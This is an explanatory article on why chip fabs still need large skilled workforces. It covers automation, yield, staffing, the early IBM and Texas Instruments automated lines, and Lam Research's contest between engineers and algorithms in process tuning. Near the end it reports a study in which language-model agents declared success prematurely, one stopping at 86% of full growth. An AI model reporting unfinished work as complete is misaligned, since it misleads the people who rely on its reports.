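# Why semiconductor fabs remain dependent on large skilled human workforces

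## What a chip fab automates and what its people do

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon usually 200 or 300 millimetres across. Each wafer holds from a few dozen to many thousands of chips, which the fab builds together, layer by layer. Few factories use more automation. In a modern fab, automated systems move all wafers between machines and enter the settings for every routine step. A large fab still employs thousands of people, mostly technicians and engineers, and some are on duty at every hour of the year.

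Fabs still need many skilled people because making a chip takes many steps, and each step must almost always go right. Machines repeat a known step better than people can, but they wear out, and their materials vary from batch to batch. When a step stops giving the right result, someone has to find out why.

### One wafer's route

Every layer of a chip goes through much the same cycle. First, a deposition tool ("tool" is the industry's word for a single production machine) covers the wafer with a film that may be only a few atoms thick. For lithography, another tool coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive material, and a scanner projects the layer's pattern onto it. A developing liquid dissolves the resist where the light fell or, with some resists, where it did not, leaving a stencil. An etcher then uses plasma, an electrically charged gas, to remove the film wherever the stencil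 leaves it bare. Cleaning tools strip off the stencil and the debris. Measurement tools check a sample of wafers for film thickness, line width, stray particles and how well the new layer lines up with the one beneath. The cycle then repeats, with other operations in between, such as implanting atoms, heating the wafer or polishing it flat.

A wafer returns many times to the same group of etchers or scanners at different stages of production, and competes for time on them with wafers for other products. Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026) report in *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* that these routes have hundreds of steps. At leading-edge nodes, the newest generations of chip process, the count reaches roughly a thousand. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites a 2021 industry estimate that production takes about 12 weeks for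 an average wafer and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, including time spent queueing.

Some queueing damages wafers, because bare metal corrodes and fresh surfaces oxidise. Engineers therefore set queue-time limits, which cap how long a wafer may wait between two steps. Wafers can also deteriorate while waiting inside a tool. *ReflecSched* (2025), a study of scheduling software, describes a cluster tool in which five processing chambers surround a central robot. The robot has to remove each wafer as soon as its step ends, because a longer stay in the chamber exposes the surface to oxidation or contamination.

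### Why small errors matter

If a process has 1,000 steps and each one independently succeeds 99.99% of the time, about 90% of wafers survive the whole process (0.9999^1000). If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, which would be a good rate in most kinds of work, only about 37% survive.

A bad step seldom ruins an entire wafer, though. More often a particle or a flaw kills one chip and spares its neighbours, so fabs watch their yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. The simplest model of yield is

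Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A × D is then the average number of fatal defects per chip, and the exponential gives the chance that a particular chip has none. For a chip of 1 square centimetre, a density of 0.1 gives a yield of about 90%, and a density of 1 gives about 37%. These match the figures for the 1,000 steps because the arithmetic is nearly identical: an average of 0.1 fatal events in one case, and of 1 in the other. Large chips fare worse. At a density of 0.1, a chip of 8 square centimetres, close to the largest that a scanner can print in one exposure, yields only about 45%.

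The formula assumes that defects land at random. Real defects tend to cluster, along a scratch for instance, so several hit the same chip. The yield is then somewhat better than the formula predicts for the same average density, but the scale of the problem stays the same. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 square centimetres. At a density of one fatal defect per square centimetre, it collects some 700 over its whole route, less than one per step, and nearly two thirds of its 1-square-centimetre chips are dead. For a 90% yield, it can collect only about 70, or one for every fourteen steps.

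The long route can delay the discovery of faults. Measurements along the way catch many of them, but some show up only in the electrical tests near the end. If a tool starts to malfunction in the third week of a 12-week route and the problem goes undetected until those tests, nine weeks of production may carry the same fault. Engineers call an unplanned departure from normal processing an excursion, and it keeps damaging wafers until somebody finds the cause.

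### What runs without hands

People shed particles, which is one reason fabs keep them away from wafers. In a modern fab, wafers travel in sealed boxes that hold up to 25. Vehicles on ceiling rails carry the boxes and lower them onto a tool's loading port, where a robot inside the tool unloads the wafers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the market in making chips designed by other firms, says in its annual report for 2025 that it is extending this transport system to connect separate fab areas.

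Older fabs often have no such system. Many have ceilings too low for overhead hoists, says Christian Felkel of the robot maker Kuka in Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*. Wheeled robots can do some of the work instead. The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries has more than 70 autonomous robots in its 200 mm fabs in Singapore and attributes a productivity gain of over 30% to them, according to its *GF At A Glance* (2025). Some companies that make older kinds of chip also use production equipment that may not fully support newer automation software, according to Mark da Silva of the industry association SEMI in Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Takes Aim At Chip Industry Workforce Training*.

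Software called the manufacturing execution system directs the boxes. It holds the full route and history of every lot (the batch of wafers in one box). When a tool becomes free, a dispatching program picks the next lot from those waiting. The system confirms that the tool is fit for the job, calls for the box and loads the recipe (the gas flows, power, pressure, time and other settings for that step). Picking the right lot is hard because a choice that suits one tool may leave another without work a week later. Yeganeh and colleagues trained a single AI program to make these choices for a whole fab, with up to thousands of candidates at a time. In detailed simulations of real industrial scenarios, it increased both the number of wafers moved and how much the tools were used. TSMC already uses AI in its dispatching system.

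Other software monitors quality using statistical process control, which plots each measurement on a chart with an upper and a lower limit, usually three standard deviations from the normal average. A reading outside the limits raises an alarm and can put the lot on hold. If readings follow a bell curve, a process that is working normally still crosses the limits about once in 370 readings, so a fab that took 10,000 readings a day would get about 27 false alarms daily. A person or another program has to sort these from the real ones.

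Fault detection works faster because it reads the tool's own sensors during the step instead of waiting for a measurement of the wafer. It compares the traces of pressure, temperature or power with normal ones and can stop the tool before the next wafer goes in. Virtual metrology uses the same sensor readings to estimate the result on wafers that never go to a measurement tool.

Run-to-run control goes further and changes the recipe. Suppose an etcher has to remove 100 nanometres of film, and the controller estimates that it removes 2.00 nanometres a second. The controller sets a time of 50 seconds, but measurement shows that only 98 nanometres came off, a rate of 1.96 nanometres a second. One reading may be noise, so the controller moves its estimate only part of the way, say halfway to 1.98, and gives the next lot 50.5 seconds. It can also adjust later steps, for example by lengthening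 the polishing time when a film comes out too thick.

All of this automation works within limits that engineers have set. A control chart shows that a measurement has shifted, but not why. A run-to-run controller can even mask a fault for a while. If an etcher is slowing down because a part is wearing out, the controller keeps lengthening the etch, and the wafer measurements stay good until the correction reaches its limit.

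TSMC applies machine learning to yield analysis, equipment faults and defect inspection, and it is now introducing generative AI to speed up its engineers' analysis of process variation. The measured gains from AI on the factory floor have been modest so far. *Between Spark and Silicon* cites a 2026 industry analysis that links AI to 3–5% higher tool throughput in selected uses. It compares this with a speed-up of 40 to 60 times in certain calculations for lithography masks, the master patterns that scanners project. Those calculations run on computers, whereas tool throughput also depends on physical steps such as the minutes a wafer must spend in a furnace.

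### Who does the rest

Much of the human work takes place at a desk. TSMC Arizona's *Process Technician* (2026), a job advertisement for the company's plant in Phoenix, describes 12-hour shifts starting at 6 a.m. or 6 p.m., mostly in an office, with occasional trips into the cleanroom. Each technician belongs to one module, such as lithography, etching or deposition, and monitors the flow of wafers and the state of the tools. Technicians respond to alarms by following a written procedure or a decision tree, and the company also expects them to use judgement in urgent cases that the procedures do not cover. The entry requirement is a high school diploma, but the job takes long training. TSMC Arizona's *2026 Technician Apprenticeship Program (Facilities, Equipment, and Process)* trains apprentices for it over 20 to 24 months, during which they learn to work with up to 25 software systems and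 more than 50 defect codes per module.

Technicians pass problems they cannot fix to engineers. McKinsey's *How semiconductor companies can fill the expanding talent gap* describes process engineers as responsible for keeping a process stable and for developing and optimising its recipes. The recipe work, known as process tuning, involves adjusting a recipe until the step gives the wanted result. Integration engineers look after the whole sequence of steps. An etch can meet its own specification and still leave a residue that spoils a film three steps later, and engineers responsible for only one of those steps would not see the connection. Yield engineers examine failed chips to find the cause. For example, they may find that the failures form a ring near the edge of the wafer and that every affected lot passed through the same chamber, which gives them a possible cause to test.

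Equipment technicians do the most obviously manual work. They carry out planned maintenance on the tools in the cleanroom, inspect the result, respond to error messages and look after spare parts. TSMC Arizona trains them for 12 to 18 months. Equipment engineers handle the harder faults, plan the maintenance and try to remove differences in behavior between nominally identical tools. Around 2024 the American toolmaker Lam Research put a maintenance robot into a customer's production fab, but Semiconductor Engineering notes that such robots rely on human direction. In the same article, Joel Warner, an engineer at Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, says that fitting an O-ring (a rubber seal) and driving a screw were still a significant challenge for robotic hands.

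Facilities staff keep the building supplied with gases, chemicals, very pure water and electricity. They change gas and chemical containers, test samples and repair pumps. On their daily rounds, the mechanical technicians look, listen and feel for problems that the plant's monitoring system has missed. The facilities apprenticeship at TSMC Arizona lasts 48 months, the longest of the apprenticeships there.

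Field service engineers also work inside the fab, installing and repairing machines for the toolmakers that employ them. McKinsey lists equipment installation and specialised maintenance among the jobs for which chip companies can bring in outside labour. A fab's own headcount therefore leaves out some of the people it needs.

The headcount is still large. GlobalFoundries' *Dresden*, a fact page about the company's German fab, lists 3,200 employees for a plant that can process 850,000 wafers of 300 mm a year. Skilled workers, technicians and master craftsmen make up 58% of them (roughly 1,850 people), and the other 42% (roughly 1,350) hold a degree. These figures don't show how many of the graduates are process engineers and how many work in non-technical jobs such as accounting. Hiring plans for a newer GlobalFoundries plant suggest that the technical share is high. The Singapore Economic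 Development Board's *GlobalFoundries opens US$4 billion expansion facility in Singapore* announced that the plant would create 1,000 jobs, 95% of them for equipment technicians, process technicians and engineers.

Scientists and engineers make up 39% of American fab workers, and technicians and operators nearly half, according to Karsten and Koslosky's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026). TSMC had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025, including 44,690 professionals and 24,917 technicians. Its total includes research and head office staff, which probably explains why its workforce has a larger share of graduates. Engineers and technicians both take time to replace. In a 2023 government survey cited by Karsten and Koslosky, companies reported that engineers new to the industry typically need one to two years of extra training.

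### Running, repairing and changing

A fab depends on people in three ways, and automation has advanced much further in one than in the other two.

In a stable process, wafers go through proven recipes on tools in good order, with materials that meet the specification. Software and robots do most of this work, while people respond to alarms and facilities staff keep supplies flowing.

Repairing means getting back to that stable state after something goes wrong, whether a pump fails or yield drops for no visible reason. Equipment technicians and field service engineers work on the machines, while process and yield engineers diagnose the problem.

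Changing a fab means introducing something it has not used or made before, such as a new product, a new tool, a chemical from another supplier, or a new generation of chips. Process engineers, integration engineers and researchers do most of this work. It never stops at a company like TSMC, which made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. A fab that made a single old design could go much longer without it, but not forever, because suppliers eventually discontinue parts and chemicals.

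If everyone stayed at home, a fab's tools would go on processing wafers for a time. But residue would build up on chamber walls, containers would run empty, and any tool that stopped on an alarm would stay stopped. A fab that can run but not repair itself will need repair before long. How soon depends on its tools and on how many problems its software can fix without help.

These differences bear on whether a ruler could enforce orders without people's cooperation. Rulers have always relied on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Automated force, meaning weapons, surveillance and policing systems that act with few or no humans, might remove that need. But it requires chips, and making chips still takes people, including the technician who fits the O-ring and the engineer who traces the bad chamber. Their work might be a human chokepoint, a task that the system cannot do without and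 that only willing people can perform. How much power that would give them depends partly on what the ruler wants from the fab. A ruler who only wanted more copies of an existing chip could do without most of the people who change processes, but would still need those who repair the tools for as long as the automated systems kept wearing out or breaking and needing replacement chips.

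## Early automated chip lines at IBM and Texas Instruments

Engineers learned to automate the running of a fab long before they made much progress on automating repairs and changes to it. IBM was running a nearly automatic chip line in 1974, and Texas Instruments built another with US military funding in the early 1990s. Both were far faster than ordinary fabs, but neither company built its later factories that way. The industry adopted parts of both designs. Of these, automated transport eliminated the most jobs, because in the 2000s it replaced the workers who carried wafers.

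### Memory chips in a day

In August 1970 William Harding took charge of the Manufacturing Research group at IBM's site in East Fishkill, New York. He gave it the single task of building an automated line that could process about 100 wafers a day, one at a time, and finish each within a day. Wafers usually took more than a month. Harding argued that IBM would gain a large advantage if its designers could test a new circuit the day after submitting it. The effort was later named Project SWIFT.

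The group chose to make the RAM II, a memory chip already in production at East Fishkill, so that it could compare its results with those of the ordinary line. On that line, machines worked on each wafer for less than 48 hours in total, and the wafer spent the rest of the month in queues. Queues also created extra work, because some cleaning steps were necessary only when wafers had been waiting. The engineers cut the processing time to less than 15 hours by dropping some steps and speeding up others. They checked the shortened process by rushing small wafers through a makeshift laboratory version of it.

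The first plan was to link the machines in a chain, like a car assembly line, where one breakdown can stop the whole line. If 20 machines each work 95% of the time and fail independently, all 20 are working at once only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). The engineers therefore added small buffers at certain points to hold wafers while someone repaired or serviced a machine.

Lithography split the chain further. The RAM II needed four exposures, and their patterns had to line up exactly. Each exposure machine distorted the image slightly differently, so the engineers planned to send each wafer back to the same machine every time to make the distortions match. These four trips divided the rest of the process into five stretches, and the engineers built an enclosure, called a sector, for each. A typical sector contained chemical baths, miniature furnaces and a unit that applied photoresist. A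 monorail car known as the taxi carried wafers between the sectors and the exposure machines. The sectors and the taxi kept the air around the wafers as clean as in a cleanroom.

Inside the sectors, the handling equipment supported wafers without gripping them. One device lifted a wafer without touching it by blowing air across its top. Harding also accepted some air tracks, on which wafers floated like pucks in air hockey. Nobody had settled whether the tracks were reliable or clean enough, but he needed the support of IBM's site in Burlington, Vermont, which had developed them.

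A central computer tracked every wafer by serial number, stored the conditions of each step and reacted when a value went out of range. Below it, each sector had a controller that moved the wafers, and each machine had its own controls so that technicians could set it up or service it separately. The designers also tried to reduce the number of settings that needed adjusting. Machines spread photoresist by spinning the wafer, and on existing lines a wrong spin speed often ruined the coating. SWIFT's spinners used motors synchronized to the mains frequency, which kept them at exactly 3,600 revolutions a minute. Engineers could still change the film's thickness by adjusting the photoresist's temperature and viscosity and the spinning time.

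The line made five continuous runs between mid-1974 and early 1975, the longest lasting 12 days. It averaged 58 wafers a day, 83% of its design maximum. A wafer took about 20 hours from start to finish, including 14 hours of processing. The yield eventually matched the best that East Fishkill's ordinary line had achieved with the same chip. The line produced 600 wafers of product quality, carrying 17,000 memory chips.

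Speed also limited the damage that a hidden fault could do, because fewer wafers were in the line at once. The average number of wafers in a line equals its daily output multiplied by the days each wafer spends there, so SWIFT held about 48 wafers at a time. An ordinary line with the same output and a 30-day turnaround would hold 1,740.

IBM trained 135 technicians, engineers and managers from its sites around the world to operate the line. That figure counts everyone who learned the system rather than the staff of one shift, but it is high for a line that made 58 wafers a day. Only one production step still needed a trained operator, who aligned each wafer before exposure. People also kept the line running and improved it. Unreliable equipment was SWIFT's main weakness, and between runs a group under Bevan Wu analysed the results and changed the machines, the process and the procedures.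 Few outsiders heard of this. IBM's own account of the line's operation, Wu's *The first automated semiconductor manufacturing system in the industry* (1988), became public 13 years after the last run.

### What IBM kept

IBM intended to build on SWIFT. By the end of 1973, its headquarters had made full automation a main objective for a new production line, which would supply chips for the Future System, a planned generation of computers. IBM cancelled the Future System in 1975, leaving the new line without a purpose. Some of the line's equipment went into another East Fishkill line, QTAT (for "quick turn around time"), which became better known than SWIFT.

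The cancellation explains IBM's decision, but not why the rest of the industry has never matched SWIFT's speed. SWIFT took about 5 hours for each lithography layer, while the fastest modern fabs take 19 hours and the average is 36. The more complex processing and much larger wafers of modern fabs explain only part of the gap.

Cost is a likely reason for much of the rest. When work arrives at random, queues grow steeply as a machine gets close to full use. In the simplest queueing model, the average time a wafer spends at a machine, including the wait, is

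T = s / (1 − u)

where s is the average processing time and u is the share of time the machine is busy. A machine that is busy half the time takes twice the processing time to deal with a wafer, and one that is busy 90% of the time takes ten times as long. Owners of expensive tools want them busy, so they put up with queues. SWIFT could run near its maximum with little waiting because it made a single product in a steady flow. A fab with many products and routes cannot keep its flow so even.

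Several of SWIFT's methods did become standard, including central transport, contact-free wafer handling and real-time process control. The idea of keeping the air clean around the wafer, rather than throughout the room, also became standard. According to Chip History's *Mihir on the History of Automation in the Semiconductor Industry*, Mihir Parikh worked at the QTAT fab before moving to Hewlett-Packard, where he and a team of engineers developed a portable clean enclosure for wafers. The industry took 20 years to adopt such enclosures as standard. Chip History's *Lessons Learned* identifies Parikh's boxes as the forerunner of the sealed boxes that now travel along fab ceilings.

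### A small fab for military chips

The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Texas Instruments programme known as MMST in September 1988. In *Microelectronics manufacturing science technology*, Blasingame and Kinsella (1993) gave as reasons the armed forces' need for small batches of specialised circuits and for replacements for old chips that nobody makes any more. The programme's planners expected a fab of this type to cost about $30 million, against at least $175 million for a conventional one, according to *Microelectronics Chip Manufacturing* (1995), an audit by the US Department of Defense's Office of the Inspector General.

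The original contract was worth $112.6 million, of which Texas Instruments agreed to pay 32%. In May 1991 budgets were short, so the Air Force and the company cut the contract to $86 million and dropped the requirement to build a facility. The programme would now only demonstrate the methods.

Like Harding, the Texas Instruments engineers processed wafers one at a time. Heating was the main obstacle, because conventional furnaces save money by heating a large batch slowly. The company developed lamp-heated chambers that heat a single wafer quickly. Moslehi, Velo and colleagues (1993) reported in *Microelectronics manufacturing science and technology (MMST)* that these chambers could handle every heating step in two manufacturing processes. Breedijk, Schaper and colleagues (1994) wrote in *Fast-cycle-time single-wafer IC manufacturing* that the demonstration line had 34 single-wafer machines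 and that wafers travelled between them in vacuum cassettes.

Sensors inside many of the machines measured conditions during processing. For many steps, software compared these measurements with a mathematical model and corrected the settings. Engineers relied on ordinary control charts for the other steps. *MMST manufacturing technology* (Barna, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1994) reported that the line completed a process of about 150 steps in less than 72 hours, making chips with 0.35-micrometre features. A 1993 pilot run covered 1,000 wafers, according to *The MMST computer-integrated manufacturing system framework* (McGehee, Hebley and Mahaffey, 1994).

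A writer in Semiconductor Digest put the speed at six hours per lithography layer and believed it was still the record for a complex chip. SWIFT had been slightly faster per layer, but on a chip with only four layers. In *A Few Challenges in the Evolution of Semiconductor Device/Manufacturing Technology*, Robert Doering attributes the three-day result mainly to single-wafer processing and computer control. Doering, who managed the programme, predicted at the time that virtually all chipmaking could work one wafer at a time by the end of the 1990s. Many tools now work that way, but fabs still heat some wafers in batches and move them in boxes of up to 25. If a tool needs two minutes per wafer, a full box takes 50 minutes, and each wafer spends 48 of them waiting.

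None of the expected military customers bought a fab. The auditors found that an Air Force repair centre in Sacramento had bought only about 200 custom chips in a year, whereas an MMST fab could make 50,000. Another centre, in Utah, found it cheaper to buy standard programmable chips at about $200 each. The auditors therefore recommended cancelling a $7.4 million extension. The Air Force objected that the programme was meant to spread new methods through the industry, not to equip its own sites, and that chipmakers were already using many of these methods. The auditors agreed that the methods worked and that companies had adopted them, but saw no military need that justified further Air Force spending.

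Texas Instruments had a stronger commercial reason to build a large plant. In August 1993, two months after the programme ended, it announced a plant costing $750 million to $1 billion to meet demand from personal computer makers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Technology* (1993). It kept the MMST software, developed it into a product line called WORKS and used it in several of its own fabs. In 1998 it agreed to sell the WORKS business, with about 100 employees, to an investment firm, according to Gores Technology Group's *Gores to Acquire CIM Unit From Texas Instruments* (1998).

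### The end of carrying wafers

In the 1990s most new fabs used 200 mm wafers. Many had automated transport between bays (groups of tools), but within a bay operators usually carried the boxes and loaded the machines. The move to 300 mm wafers made this impractical. A full box of 25 wafers weighed about 16 pounds (7 kg), twice as much as before, and the Intel engineers Jefferson and Willbrandt (1999) considered the risk of injury too high. Intel decided to automate all transport within the bays of its 300 mm fabs.

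IBM opened its own 300 mm fab in 2002, again in East Fishkill. In its 200 mm fabs, employees had identified each box of wafers by its bar code and carried it from tool to tool, occasionally to the wrong machine. These mistakes were becoming more expensive because a full box of 300 mm wafers could hold $2 million worth of chips, according to Automation World's *Making Every Chip Count* (2005). In the new fab, overhead vehicles moved the boxes, and each tool read a radio tag on the box before loading the recipe.

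Michael Passow, an engineering manager at IBM, put the cost of fully automating a fab at $100 million or more in eWeek's *IBMs Chip Plant Elevates Automation* (2005). The whole plant cost between $2 billion and $3 billion. Passow said the key was "getting the people out of the process", because mistakes began with people. Nobody could touch a wafer along its route unless a tool failed. The route still took about a month, so wafers still waited in queues even though people no longer carried them.

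The line could keep running unattended, but the plant worked two 12-hour shifts every day of the year. IBM told Automation World that it needed fewer employees than it would have without the automation, but the article gives no numbers. Texas Instruments expected to employ 750 people at the plant it announced in 1993 and up to 1,000 at a $3 billion plant for 300 mm wafers that it announced ten years later, according to *TI Building New $3B Fab in Texas* (Singer, 2003). Expected jobs per billion dollars fell from 750–1,000 to about 330. The comparison is rough, because inflation and more expensive tools explain part of the fall and both job figures are forecasts. Still, it suggests that fabs came to need fewer people for their size, while the number of people in each new fab stayed high.

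The jobs themselves changed. One American fab merged its operator and technician jobs into a single occupation, whose members did 90% of the basic preventive maintenance, such as daily checks and chamber cleaning. GlobalFoundries planned to staff its newer Singapore plant almost entirely with technicians and engineers. Automation also added equipment to maintain, including thousands of tag readers and 600 miles of network cable at IBM's fab.

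Automating wafer transport did little to reduce the work of running the processes. A reporter for Texas Monthly's *Wafer Madness* spent time in MOS 11, a fab built in Austin in 1991, and found that its machinery "needs constant adjusting". New generations of chips added to that work. The MMST line made 0.35-micrometre chips, but the plant that Texas Instruments announced two months later was for features as small as 0.25 micrometres. IBM set aside about a quarter of its new cleanroom for research and development, and within three years of opening the fab it was building an annex for the next generation. Overhead vehicles can carry a box of wafers the same way whatever chips are on them, but the recipes have to change because smaller features need different films, etches and exposures. SWIFT had largely avoided this problem by making a chip that IBM already knew how to make.

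## Process tuning: Lam Research's contest between engineers and algorithms

Process engineers still find most new recipes by trial and error. In 2023 the toolmaker Lam Research published the results of a contest to see whether algorithms could do this more cheaply. The best engineer found a working recipe for a simulated etch at a cost of $105,000, while the experiments chosen by an algorithm working alone cost $739,000. The cheapest approach, in which the engineer started and an algorithm finished, typically cost $52,000. Those algorithms began with no knowledge of physics or chemistry. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with language models, which do have such knowledge.

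### What an etch engineer adjusts

The contest in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) used a common task, etching a deep, narrow hole in a silicon dioxide film with plasma, through an opening in a photoresist stencil, or mask. The recipe has 11 settings: the pressure, two radio-frequency powers, the flows of five gases, the frequency of the power pulses, the share of time the power is on, and the wafer's temperature.

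These settings interact. The plasma turns fluorocarbon gases into fragments that react with the silicon dioxide and carry it away as gas. The same fluorocarbons leave a Teflon-like coating that protects the mask and the walls of the hole. The hole bulges and the mask wears away if the coating is too thin, but the etch stops before the hole is deep enough if there is too much of it. Oxygen thins the coating, so an engineer who changes the flow of one gas may have to adjust the others.

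A recipe had to meet six targets at once. The hole had to be 2,250 to 2,750 nanometres deep and 190 to 210 nanometres wide, both at the top and at its widest point. Its width near the bottom could differ from its width at the top by at most 15 nanometres. The etch had to advance at least 100 nanometres a minute and leave at least 350 nanometres of the mask's original 750.

Trying just ten values of each setting in every combination would take 100 billion experiments. Engineers usually test about a hundred recipes. Each test uses up a wafer and tool time, and someone then has to examine the hole under an electron microscope. One real test costs $1,000 and takes half a day, according to *Big data, little data, and virtual twins* (Gottscho, 2024). Kanarik and co-authors, including Gottscho, a Lam executive, call this the "little data" problem because experiments cost too much to supply the data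 a reliable predictive model would need.

### Bayesian optimisation

All the algorithms in the contest used Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for problems in which every experiment is expensive. The program starts with a few experiments, often random ones, and fits a statistical model to the results. For any untested recipe, the model gives a prediction and an uncertainty, which is usually small near recipes already tested and large far from them. A formula then combines the two to choose the next experiment. One of Lam's algorithms used a rule of this kind, which picks the recipe with the lowest value of

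L = m − k × s

where m is the predicted distance from the targets, s is the uncertainty of that prediction, and k sets how much weight the uncertainty gets.

If k is 2, a recipe with a predicted distance of 0.30 and an uncertainty of 0.05 scores 0.20. Another, with a predicted distance of 0.40 and an uncertainty of 0.20, scores 0. The program tries the second recipe first. Its predicted result is worse, but it has a better chance of turning out very good. The program then adds the new result to its data, refits the model and chooses again.

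That algorithm used a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results. The second algorithm, a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, sorts past recipes into a better and a worse group and favours settings typical of the better one. The third used a simple linear model. None of them had any information about plasmas, so they could learn the effect of oxygen only by paying for experiments that varied it.

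### Engineers against algorithms

Kanarik first thought of holding the contest on real wafers. Gottscho suggested a simulator because differences between wafers and tools would have made the comparison less clear, according to *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development* (2023), a Silicon Semiconductor interview with Kanarik. Players submitted recipes in batches and received the six measurements and a picture of each hole. They paid $1,000 per recipe and another $1,000 per batch.

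Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. Three people with no relevant experience also took part. The engineers reasoned from what they knew about plasmas and nearly always changed only one or two settings at a time. They improved quickly at first, in a stage Kanarik and colleagues call rough tuning, then struggled during fine tuning to meet all six targets together. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress. One senior engineer won, spending $105,000 on 84 recipes in 21 batches.

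Lam ran each of the three algorithms 100 times, starting each run with 32 random recipes and then testing one recipe at a time. Lam stopped a run once it had cost as much as the winning engineer's. Only 13 of the 300 runs met the targets for less, 11 with the Gaussian process and two with the Parzen estimator. Lam let one Parzen run continue, and it met the targets at $739,000. This is the best-known figure for an algorithm working alone, but it comes from a single run of an algorithm that was not the best of the three.

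The prices also put the algorithms at a disadvantage. After the first 32 recipes, each of their tests cost $2,000 because every recipe was its own batch, while the winning engineer's tests cost $1,250 on average. This explains only part of the gap, since the $739,000 run used about 385 recipes, which would have cost about $480,000 even at the engineer's average price.

### When to hand over

Lam then gave the algorithms the data the winning engineer had collected up to one of five points, labelled A to E. The engineer also narrowed the range of each setting, for example pressure from 5–120 millitorr to 12–30, and had no further input once the algorithm took over.

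Much of the engineer's contribution was knowing which recipes to rule out. The narrower ranges alone raised a random recipe's chance of meeting the targets from 0.003% to 0.27%, though the first figure is rough because it rests on about one success in 35,000 samples. Picking recipes at random within those ranges would have beaten the engineer's cost about 13% of the time, compared with 11% for the best algorithm searching the full space.

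With the data up to point A, the algorithms beat the engineer's cost in 20–43% of runs. All three did best at point C, where the Gaussian process had a median total cost of $52,000, including the engineer's share. Gottscho gives a success rate of 99% for the best handover. Plotted against the amount of data from the engineer, total cost forms a V with its lowest point at C. Up to point C, each additional experiment by the engineer cuts the algorithm's costs by more than the experiment costs. Beyond it, the engineer is fine-tuning, and the same money would be better spent on experiments chosen by the algorithm.

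Lam could identify the best handover point, point C, only afterwards, and it depends on the engineer, the algorithm and the process. Kanarik told Silicon Semiconductor that a wide range of handover points still saved money, so a fab would not have to choose the exact best one. Algorithms generally did better with data from senior engineers, although one junior engineer's data was just as useful.

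Some tuning jobs begin near the bottom of the V. Fabs often have to retune a proven recipe for another chamber, and Kanarik and colleagues expect the right side of the curve to dominate there. A fab that kept making the same chips would mostly need this kind of tuning, so even the algorithms of 2023 might have handled much of its tuning. New processes still needed an engineer to start the tuning.

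### How far the result reaches

The contest covered one process step, run in a simulator that its makers had adjusted until it qualitatively reproduced real results. The simulator "is not precisely predictive", according to the abstract of Gottscho's talk *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*. The simulated hole was about 12 times as deep as it was wide, but the ratio exceeds 50 in some memory chips, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Cryogenic Etch*. The players etched only a single hole, whereas the etch on a real wafer has to be uniform from centre to edge. Semiconductor Engineering's *Etch Processes Push Toward Higher Selectivity, Cost Control* lists this uniformity among the four things etch engineers care about most.

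Only six engineers took part, so individual talent could explain much of the gap between senior and junior players. Lam also has a commercial interest because it sells etchers and process-simulation software, though it is hard to say which result would have suited it better. Kanarik, a former process engineer, was sceptical of the algorithms at first and found it "very reassuring" that they needed human help.

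More important than any of this, the algorithms had no built-in knowledge of physics and did not use the pictures of the hole that the engineers could study. Kanarik and colleagues expected that algorithms with such knowledge could take over from the engineers earlier in the tuning.

### Language models in the engineer's place

A language model has learned about plasmas and surface chemistry from its training text, so it might do the rough tuning that the older algorithms did badly. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested this on a simpler process, atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film by exposing the wafer to two gases in turn. Each exposure stops adding material once the surface is full, and the task is to find the shortest exposures that fill it.

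Agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 received a short explanation of the process, chose experiments on a simulated reactor and decided when to stop. They reported success in 199 of 200 runs, after an average of about 5 to 26 experiments depending on the case. Some of these reports were premature. In one slow process where the starting exposures were much too short, the GPT-5 agent stopped at an average of 86% of full growth. Yanguas-Gil found the agents' reasoning sound but sometimes skewed by their own earlier choices, and the exposure times they chose varied considerably between runs. The task had two settings instead of 11, and far stronger models have come out since.

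Searches with more variables have given mixed results. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an earlier search for a catalyst with 25 variables and a budget of 160 experiments. A team of experts found a more active catalyst than a language model found in either of two runs. The model had concentrated on a narrow group of mixtures and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The paper also describes work in which combining a language model with Bayesian optimisation beat Bayesian optimisation alone, especially when the model's hypotheses guided the first experiments, though in some settings the language model did as well or better by itself. The combined method is Lam's strategy with a language model in the engineer's place.

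A laboratory that makes lithium compounds uses the same order with real samples. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), language-model agents propose experiments from the start, and the laboratory adds Bayesian optimisation once there are enough data. Language models have also begun to write recipes for the kind of equipment that fabs use. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that wrote recipes for a real sputtering machine, which deposits thin films, and checked the results by measuring how the films reflected X-rays. The machine made mirrors, though, which need far fewer steps than chips.

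### Trials by toolmakers and chip researchers

Lam was using its approach on real processes by 2023, with good results, though Kanarik said this work was at an "infant" stage. Other researchers have applied Bayesian optimisation to cutting finished wafers into chips, in *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025). Lam's American competitor Applied Materials has advertised for a process engineer to speed up development with a "predictive Large Language Model" and physics-based models. The job includes delivering processes for chips four generations ahead, so the company evidently still wants an engineer to run the software.

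*VPEvolve* (2026) presents a "virtual process engineer" for lithography. Light blurs and distorts small patterns, so software alters the shapes on the mask to compensate, and engineers write recipes for that software. In *VPEvolve*, a language model edits these recipes using process manuals and an analysis of the chip's layout. It can test ten versions per case on a commercial tool. These recipes are easier to automate than etch recipes because each test is a computation that doesn't require a wafer.

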